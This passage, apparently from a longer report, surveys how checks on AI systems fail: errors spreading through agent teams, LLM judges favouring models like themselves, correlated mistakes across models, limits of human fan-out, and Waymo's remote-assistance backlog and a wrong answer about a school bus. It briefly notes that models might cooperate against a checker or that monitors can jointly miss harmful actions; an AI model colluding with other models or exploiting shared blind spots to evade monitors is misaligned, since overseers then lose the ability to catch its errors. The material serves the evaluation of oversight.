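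These experiments may exaggerate the problem. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the other models' messages themselves, and *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that a model may recognise a summary of other opinions as a classic psychology experiment. When models inferred one another's views from a round-table conversation instead, herding shrank and in some set-ups disappeared. Models that reason at length before answering also seem to change their answers less often. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that one such model did so only 2–6% of the time during debate, compared with 42–90% for other models of similar size. Even so, the agents lost some correct answers during debate. On one set of questions, the share that at least one of ten agents answered correctly fell from 75% to 73%.

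When agents divide up a task, mistakes can also spread because each agent builds on what the last one wrote. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. They gave the first agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In chains, the error moved one step at a time. In teams with a central coordinator, it reached all the workers once the coordinator had accepted it. Where agents broadcast their messages to one another, it spread almost at once. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in teams where some agents were assigned as reviewers.

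Agents are more likely to adopt such an error when it is repeated. Xie and colleagues treat each message that repeats it as a separate chance for the next agent to adopt it. If one message persuades an agent 40% of the time, three messages persuade it 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time, even though all three may come from the same mistake. The experiment probably shows a bad case, because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's instructions, which models normally trust. It measures how far an error spreads after an agent has accepted it, but not how often agents accept errors in the first place.

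*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a forecasting test, though no error had been planted. The later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case from the same test, criticism from other agents eliminated a correct minority view.

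Teams of AI agents seem to contain errors better when a coordinator checks their work than when they work separately. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Relative to a single agent, errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately, 7.8-fold in teams that talked as equals and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked the work. Separate votes do well on test questions, but separate work did badly in these trials because each step of a long task depends on the one before, and a vote at the end comes too late. The growth of errors did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams, such as efficiency, which weakens the case for central checking. Performance depended far more on the task, ranging from 81% better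 than a single agent in financial analysis to 70% worse in step-by-step planning.

### When the check is missing or wrong

Cemri and colleagues looked at how often the checking step itself fails. They studied 1,642 logs from seven agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme they call MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Three of the types concern the end of the task, where a check should take place:

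- The check was missing or incomplete in 8.2% of all the failures they labelled.
- The team did check its work, but wrongly, in 9.1%.
- The team stopped too early in 6.2%.

Together these make up 23.5% of the labelled failures. A reviewer that doesn't properly check the work is therefore about as common a problem as one that reaches the wrong verdict. For the retailer, the first kind of reviewer might be an agent that confirms a claim form is complete but never opens the receipt. Better checks do help. In one system, success rose by 15.6% when Cemri and colleagues added a check of whether the result met the task's overall goal. But most of the failures began earlier, in how people had set up the team or how the agents worked together, and a final check can catch such a failure only if it shows in the result.

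The percentages may not apply to every kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared one coordinator and one workspace. When agents work for different people and hold private information, some of the MAST failures cannot occur and new ones appear.

### Spotting a faulty judge without knowing the answers

A supervisor often cannot tell whether a judge's verdict is right, but can still see whether two judges contradict each other. Suppose two judges rule on the same 1,000 refund decisions and disagree on 120. One judge must be wrong in each of those 120 cases. Without reading any of the cases, the supervisor can conclude that at least one judge made 60 or more errors and is therefore less than 95% accurate.

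Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this idea into a general test. The supervisor sets a standard, for example that each judge must correctly judge at least 80% of the wrong decisions and at least 80% of the right ones. A program then goes through every possible number of wrong decisions and checks whether both judges could meet the standard, given how often each raised a flag. If no number makes this possible, at least one judge falls short.

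Suppose judge A flags 50 out of 100 decisions and judge B flags 10. For A to meet the standard, at least 38 of the 100 decisions must be wrong, because otherwise A has flagged too many correct ones. For B to meet it, at most 12 can be wrong, because otherwise B has missed too many. These conditions cannot both hold, so the alarm goes off.

When the alarm goes off, at least one judge is certainly at fault, provided that every case has a right answer. If the cases are too ambiguous to have one, the fault may lie in the test. The alarm cannot show which judge is at fault. In the example, A may be too strict or B too lenient, and a person has to examine some of the claims to find out.

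The absence of an alarm proves much less than an alarm does, because two judges who flag the same number of decisions will pass this version of the test even if they never flag the same ones. A stricter version that compares their verdicts case by case can catch this. Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstration, which uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, does not work as described. An answer key with 5 wins for the first chatbot, 15 for the second and 5 ties would let both judges meet the paper's standard of more than 50% on each kind of answer, so the test should not have raised an alarm. The test's logic holds, but its practical value has yet to be shown.

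No version of the test can detect when judges agree on a wrong answer, which they may do because they share blind spots. Models might also cooperate against a checker, or the checker might join them.

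## When the checking machines make the same mistakes

Engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, separate teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. The method assumes, as Condorcet's theorem does, that errors are independent. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and another pair controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden. If the railway programs disagreed, the signals turned red, but a mistake made by both would go unnoticed.

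### Separately written programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption statistically. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted version.

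The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults involved versions from both universities, so contact between classmates does not explain them. Some parts of the task were easy to get wrong. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another failed.

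Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also found no sign that the critics had tested statistically whether their own programs failed independently. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics did run such a test, on 20 versions from four universities, using a method close to the one the critics recommended. The team also rejected independence, which is better evidence than either side's arguments about method.

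Voting did reduce failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for life-critical software, which must fail extremely rarely.

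In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems and 23 models to write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of these versions never failed, but at least two failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The main cause was that many agents computed the circle that passes through three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that encloses them, as the task required. This mistake appeared in all three languages. Among pairs of faulty versions from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

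Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one bad version caused more than half of all the single-version failures, and two sound versions can easily outvote it. Voting did much less to prevent failures from the shared mistake. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed, while the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, close to the worst group's 419.

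### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in more than 350 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. In a third test, 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

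When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

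The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are close to the right one. Agreement above 33% therefore doesn't prove that models learned their mistakes from a common source. But whatever the cause, a supervisor can't rely on a second model to catch errors it shares with the first.

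### How shared errors distort a judge's scores

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake itself, and a right answer as wrong if its own answer is wrong. The first error mostly benefits models weaker than the judge, and the second penalises stronger ones.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a weaker model 60 and a stronger one 90. For simplicity, suppose also that each model gets right every question that a less accurate one does, and that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

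- The weaker model fails on all 20 questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge credits it with 12 of them, so its score rises from 60 to 72.
- The stronger model fails on 10 of those questions and gets credit for 6. But it loses credit for the other 10, which it alone got right, so its score falls from 90 to 86.

A true gap of 30 points has shrunk to 14. Similarly, the retailer's refund agents would score well for accepting forged receipts if the judge also accepted them.

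By 2024, several studies had found that language models favour their own outputs when they act as judges. A common precaution is to leave the judge's own model out of the comparison. This may not be enough, because Kim and colleagues found that some judges also inflated the scores of other models from the same company. The models only chose among fixed options, so writing style cannot explain that result.

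Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour any model that resembles them. Simple agreement is a poor measure of resemblance, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

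Observed agreement is the chance that both models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a and b, and each question has k options, it is

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

A similarity score of 0 means that two models are no more alike than their accuracy implies, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models agree on 85% of four-option questions. If each is right 90% of the time, equally accurate but unrelated models would agree 81% of the time, so the similarity is only 0.20. If each is right 50% of the time, the agreement expected from unrelated models falls to 33%, and the similarity rises to 0.78.

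Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. After controlling for accuracy, they still found a significant correlation for every judge, between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model scored 51%.

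These are correlations. To prove cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Better models may therefore be better checkers individually, but combining them may help less.

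### Majority votes in 2026

More recent models still make the same mistakes as one another. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a supervisor could use that only by knowing which model to believe on each question. Some of the hardest questions concerned a document the models did not have or a ruling made after their training.

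In Manrique and colleagues' study, the majority vote was right more often than 11 of the 15 models and about 10 points more often than the average model. Voting can therefore be useful to an organisation that does not know which model is best. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that majority voting does not help.

Kohli tested nine AI judges from seven makers. They judged how one sentence relates to another (MNLI and SNLI), which of two explanations fits a story better (AlphaNLI), and which of two chatbot answers is better (RewardBench). Together, their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. Kohli also estimated how well the judges would have done together if their errors had been independent.

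| Test | Best single model | Majority vote | Estimated vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% | – |
| Kohli, MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Kohli, SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous in 319 of 1,000 cases and wrong in 9.1% of those. If they had erred independently, they would have been wrong in about 0.02%. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Human panels did better by the same measure. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, but this treats the people as interchangeable. The comparison may also favour human panels because the majority view of 100 people defined the right answers.

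### Mixing makers and kinds of checker

Using judges from different companies seems to help only a little. In Kohli's panel, judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.44 when the judges came from the same company and 0.39 on average when they came from different ones. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the panel's value fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93, because the best judges failed on the same hard cases. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same company as Opus.

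Choosing models for variety can also mean accepting weaker ones. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms hired better applicants when they used the latest model from each AI company than when they picked models at random, although the latest models shared more errors.

Some mixed groups have done well, including the 21 judges in *SynthAVE*. In 2024, Verga and colleagues' panel of smaller models outperformed single large judges on six datasets, though those models are now old. Kohli sees no contradiction with the nine-judge results, because Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, not the best one. Differences between models also seem to help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models gained more where the two had made different mistakes, even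 after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

A more radical approach is to combine different kinds of checker. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three low-cost language models on 5,003 judgments for which human ratings existed. The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Each judge applied the same written criteria to items such as essays and chatbot replies.

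The decision models were much cheaper than the language models and often about as accurate, but they made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's most confident errors on graded scales and checked how the language models had judged those cases. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models from the same makers still repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors.

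As a result, letting a decision model handle the easy cases and pass its doubtful ones to a low-cost language model added at most 2.7 points to the accuracy of the best single judge, though it reduced costs, often by more than half. Essays by language learners were an exception to the pattern. The language models were wrong on all 36 of the verdicts where the decision model had made a confident error, but this was no more often than chance would predict.

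Some of these shared errors may be matters of opinion. In the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The two kinds of checker may also be more alike than they look. The Decider is a retrained language model, and its training code takes some labels from an OpenAI model. TypeSafe, which makes Jev, has not disclosed its training data.

### Human labels and mechanical checks

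Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each judge's verdicts with known right answers, separately for each model it evaluates, because the same judge can overrate one model and underrate another. The retailer could have clerks carefully decide a random sample of claims and see how often each judge disagrees with the clerks. In Kohli's tests, about 200 labelled cases were enough for a stable estimate of how many votes a panel was worth.

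Human labels are more useful for choosing one judge than for weighting the votes of a panel. On SNLI, using labels to find the best judge could have gained 6.5 points over the majority vote. Weighting each judge's vote by its measured accuracy gained nothing on SNLI and 0.2 points on MNLI. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting its bias can at best halve the number of human labels required.

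Manrique and colleagues found that an AI judge ranked models' written legal answers in nearly the same order as human experts did. But a judge can get the order right and still score every model too generously, so validating it also requires comparing its scores with the experts' scores.

Checks that do not rely on a model's judgment at least partly avoid this problem. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, running the code was enough to reject 21 of the 69 attempts, including 12 that had not produced the required program. The retailer's payment software could similarly refuse any refund larger than the original payment. In the Colombian study, only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct, and searching an official register would reveal the ones that do not exist.

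Such checks cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, which is how the circle mistake went undetected. A few tests with long, thin triangles would probably have revealed it, but someone would have had to foresee the difficulty. Knight and Leveson cite a 1988 study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures. They suggest that people who write tests overlook the same things as people who write programs.

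### From test questions to agents

Most of the evidence on language models comes from tasks with a short list of possible answers. When a question has only three wrong options, two mistaken models can easily pick the same one, whereas an agent can go wrong in many more ways. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both name this as a limitation of their work. Kohli adds that judges' errors may be more or less alike when they review code or long written answers.

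A checker that can only accept or reject an action can miss a bad one only by accepting it, so two monitors can overlook a harmful command for unrelated reasons and both let it through. Knight and Leveson similarly found that seemingly unrelated faults in their programs often caused failures on the same input. The coding agents' circle mistake is the closest of these results to agents' everyday work, but it concerns how agents write programs. None of these studies measured how often several models monitoring the same agent miss the same harmful action. An organisation could estimate this for its own monitors by adding known bad actions to a set of test logs and counting how many get past every monitor.

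## How many machines one person can supervise

A person who supervises a group of machines may catch errors that the machines share, but only if the person has enough time for each machine. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers began to measure the limits of one person's attention. Their main measure is fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once.

### The fan-out formula

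In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) derive fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again, including the time to work out what has happened to the robot, decide what it should do next and enter the command.

Suppose a robot works alone for 9 minutes after each 1-minute interaction. It then takes up 1 minute in every 10 of the person's time. Olsen and Goodrich call this fraction the robot's attention demand:

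attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

If each robot needs a tenth of the person's time, the person can keep ten of them going. Fan-out is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot can be neglected for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of interaction, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The person spends a minute on each robot in turn and returns to the first just as its 9 minutes run out. A driver cannot neglect an ordinary car at all, so the fan-out is 1.

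*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) instead divides a robot's activity time by the interaction time. Activity time runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another. The two formulas agree if the robot keeps working during the interaction, as a car does while its driver steers. A factory robot usually stands still while someone sets it up. If the robots in the example did the same, the person could still look after ten, but only nine would be working at any moment.

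Both formulas assume that the person turns to each robot as soon as it needs help. In practice, the person may be busy with another robot or may not have noticed that this one has stopped. Cummings and colleagues therefore added waiting time, in a formula that Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, give as

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

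If each intervention adds half a minute of waiting, fan-out falls from 10 to 9/1.5 + 1 = 7. The wait makes every intervention 50% longer, even though it is short compared with the 9 minutes of independent work.

### How well the formula predicts performance

Olsen and Wood tested their formula on simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. Eight people at a time competed for prizes, each with 18 robots, more than anyone could use. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots active. The most capable robots, which planned routes around nearby obstacles, stayed active 3.3 times as long per command as the simplest ones, and their fan-out was 3.5 times as high (5.1 compared with 1.5). The two increases are close, as the formula predicts, because all the robots had the same controls and so should have needed about the same interaction time.

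Fan-out for the same robots varied widely with the conditions. The route-planning robots reached 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles, but only 4.0 on a smaller display, where people had to scroll to see the whole maze. The formula fitted worst when fan-out was close to 1, because people then gave a single robot a stream of commands and did little planning.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress alone. The times they measured were much longer than those in actual use. People often redirected a robot before it reached a dead end, or gave it only short trips because they did not trust it with longer ones.

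Crandall and Cummings set a harder test, to predict the team size at which performance peaks. Twelve people each played eight-minute sessions with two, four, six or eight simulated robots. They sent the robots into a maze to collect objects, and lost any robot still inside at the end. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, but people with six or eight robots also lost more robots than people with two or four. Overall, performance was best with four to six robots.

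None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tried gave this answer consistently. The basic formula's result changed with the team size used for the measurements, because neglect time depended partly on how many robots a person had. People with two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened neglect time, while people with eight left each robot alone for longer. Adding waiting time to the formula made the predictions more consistent but too low. People also became worse at choosing which robot to help next as the team grew.

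Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into how long the robot can actually work alone, which sets an upper limit on fan-out, and how long the person thinks it can. The more these differ, the further actual fan-out falls below the limit. In their study, this model was more accurate than the two most common older ones, both of which overestimated fan-out.

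By the basic formula, if a supervisor doesn't trust the nine-minute robot and checks it after 4 minutes, fan-out is 5 instead of 10. Improving the robot so that it could work alone for 20 minutes would not raise fan-out until the supervisor trusted it enough to check less often. Too much trust is also a problem, because a robot that gets stuck after 9 minutes may then stand idle until someone looks.

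### Robots that act as a group

The formulas also assume that the robots work independently, so that each needs its own instructions and the person can help one without affecting the rest. Robots in a swarm, however, coordinate as a group. A single command can redirect all of them, so doubling their number need not double the person's work. The formulas assume that an independent robot does worse the longer the person ignores it, but a swarm left alone between commands may do better for a while as its members adjust to one another.

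Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, call this effect neglect benevolence. In their experiment, 21 people steered a group of 40 simulated robots searching for 40 targets. After each command, every robot misjudged the new direction by a random amount, then corrected itself by averaging its direction with its neighbours'. With enough time, robots that stayed in contact agreed on a direction. A new command brought the errors back, so a person who intervened too soon could scatter the group. Scattering made targets harder to find, because a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once.

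The researchers compared normal control with two versions in which signals took 10 seconds to travel each way.

| Condition | Direction commands | Connectedness of the group | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay, with a display that predicted the robots' positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay made people give fewer commands, so the robots stayed better connected. People still found fewer targets than without a delay, although the predictive display made up most of the difference. This is indirect evidence for neglect benevolence, because the researchers varied the delay, not the waiting itself. It shows that frequent commands can disrupt a group, but not that waiting longer improves the overall result.

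### Developers with several coding agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who had run several AI coding agents at once. Eleven of them divided the work so that the agents would not change one another's code. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

Eight of the 14 developers usually ran three agents at once, and most of the group ran between two and four. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who could hand small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. Idle agents were a familiar problem, as developers would switch to an agent's window and find that it had stopped some time earlier to ask a question.

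Long and colleagues built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run side by side, records each agent's work and shows which agents have finished or need an answer. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried it on small coding tasks. Each had 20 minutes for one project with the tool and 20 minutes for another without it.

| Measure (average) | Without the tool | With the tool |
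|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool, but the small rises in the last two rows were not statistically significant. A study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement. The interviews suggest another reason: the tool showed developers when an agent needed attention but not whether its code was right. One developer tended to keep moving forward and inspect the agents' work less deeply when using the tool. When Long and colleagues asked which set-up made the output easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference.

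The developers did not have to review any code in either condition, so the 63% gain measures how well they kept the agents busy. Proper review would lengthen every interaction. If an agent works for 9 minutes on a 1-minute instruction but its code takes another 5 minutes to read, fan-out drops from 10 to 9/6 + 1 = 2.5. It may be lower still, because Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140–200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20–40. At those speeds, one person could not keep up with even a single agent that wrote continuously, and approving one change after another is also tiring.

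### Remote help for driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles are a public example of a high ratio of machines to people. *Advice, not control* (2026), a post by the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the best-known figures. It reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, but this ratio is not the fan-out that the formula describes, because no assistant watches 43 cars at once and the fleet figure includes any cars that are parked or charging. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, and an available assistant with the right training answers it. The assistant then returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from any other car.

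In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about such arrangements. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that an exchange typically lasts only seconds and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. It tracks requests by city and time of day, and uses this data and trip forecasts to decide how many assistants it needs.

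Outsiders cannot check whether such staffing is adequate. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its driving system, and that requests per mile have fallen. But without the number of requests and the time each one takes, outsiders cannot calculate how much of the assistants' time the vehicles use.

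### When requests arrive together

A shared pool works well only if the machines need help at different times, so even complete averages would not be enough. The following example uses invented numbers, not Waymo's.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road. Each car requests help once an hour, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. The basic formula gives a fan-out of 59.5/0.5 + 1 = 120, so nine assistants should be enough, and the company puts ten on duty. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute, and about 17 arrive. If requests come at random, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait at about 9 seconds.

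Then the power fails in part of the city, and 300 cars request help at almost the same moment. At 20 answers a minute, the last car waits 15 minutes. Other cars keep sending their usual requests, so the backlog shrinks by only about three a minute and takes an hour and a half to clear. Yet the 300 extra requests add only 1.25% to the day's total of 24,000, so a company that planned its staffing around the daily average would hardly notice them.

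| Response to the power failure | Extra requests | Assistants | Longest wait in the burst | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 10 | 15 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 300 | 20 | 7.5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| The company tells the cars about the failure, and 90% no longer need to ask | 30 | 10 | 1.5 minutes | 9 minutes |

Even with twice the staff, some cars would stand for more than seven minutes. To answer all 300 requests within two minutes, the company would need 75 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Preventing the requests works better and costs less, but 270 cars then drive on without a person's confirmation. This is worthwhile only if the cars handle dark traffic lights reliably on their own.

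The problem resembles that of correlated errors. Ten assistants can serve 1,000 cars if the cars run into trouble independently, but one event can leave hundreds of them needing help at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

A failure of this kind happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported in its first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledged "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting in already congested streets.

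Waymo (2026) later gave the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, a more detailed timeline. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars handled them without notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions until they got a response. Waymo had been returning cars to the depot since about 3 pm because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 pm it suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

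The figure of roughly 1,500 reported for the blackout is a count of stoppages, not vehicles. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Only 829 of its cars drove there during that time, so some must have stopped more than once. Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet was about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly reports nearly 1,600 stoppages, but the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500.

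The backlog did not cause all of these stops. Waymo points out that the count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The city counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which is consistent with the remaining 4%.

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. First responders had to move at least two cars themselves. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond, in one case taking almost an hour. Even if stopping is the cautious choice for a single car, it endangers other people when the car blocks an ambulance.

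Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" (Mexico Business News, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). Missy Cummings, who helped to develop the waiting-time formula, said it showed the need to regulate remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). In January, however, Waymo told the regulator that the episode raised no safety or reliability issues for the new rules to address. At the hearing in March, the company apologised for the disruption and took responsibility for gaps in communication.

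Waymo has since made several changes:

- A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, so that staff can act sooner.
- Staff can mark an area as blacked out, and cars there no longer need to request confirmation at each dark light.
- Dispatchers on its emergency hotline receive more training, and a new triage system ranks problems by urgency.

The second change addresses the cause of the backlog, as in the last row of the invented example. However, it depends on staff recognising the event in time, and it covers only blackouts. An earthquake or a flood could produce a burst of different requests. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say when the company would increase its capacity to respond. They also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although Waymo had published its worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

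### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Fan-out and queue lengths measure how quickly people respond to machines, but not whether they respond correctly. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

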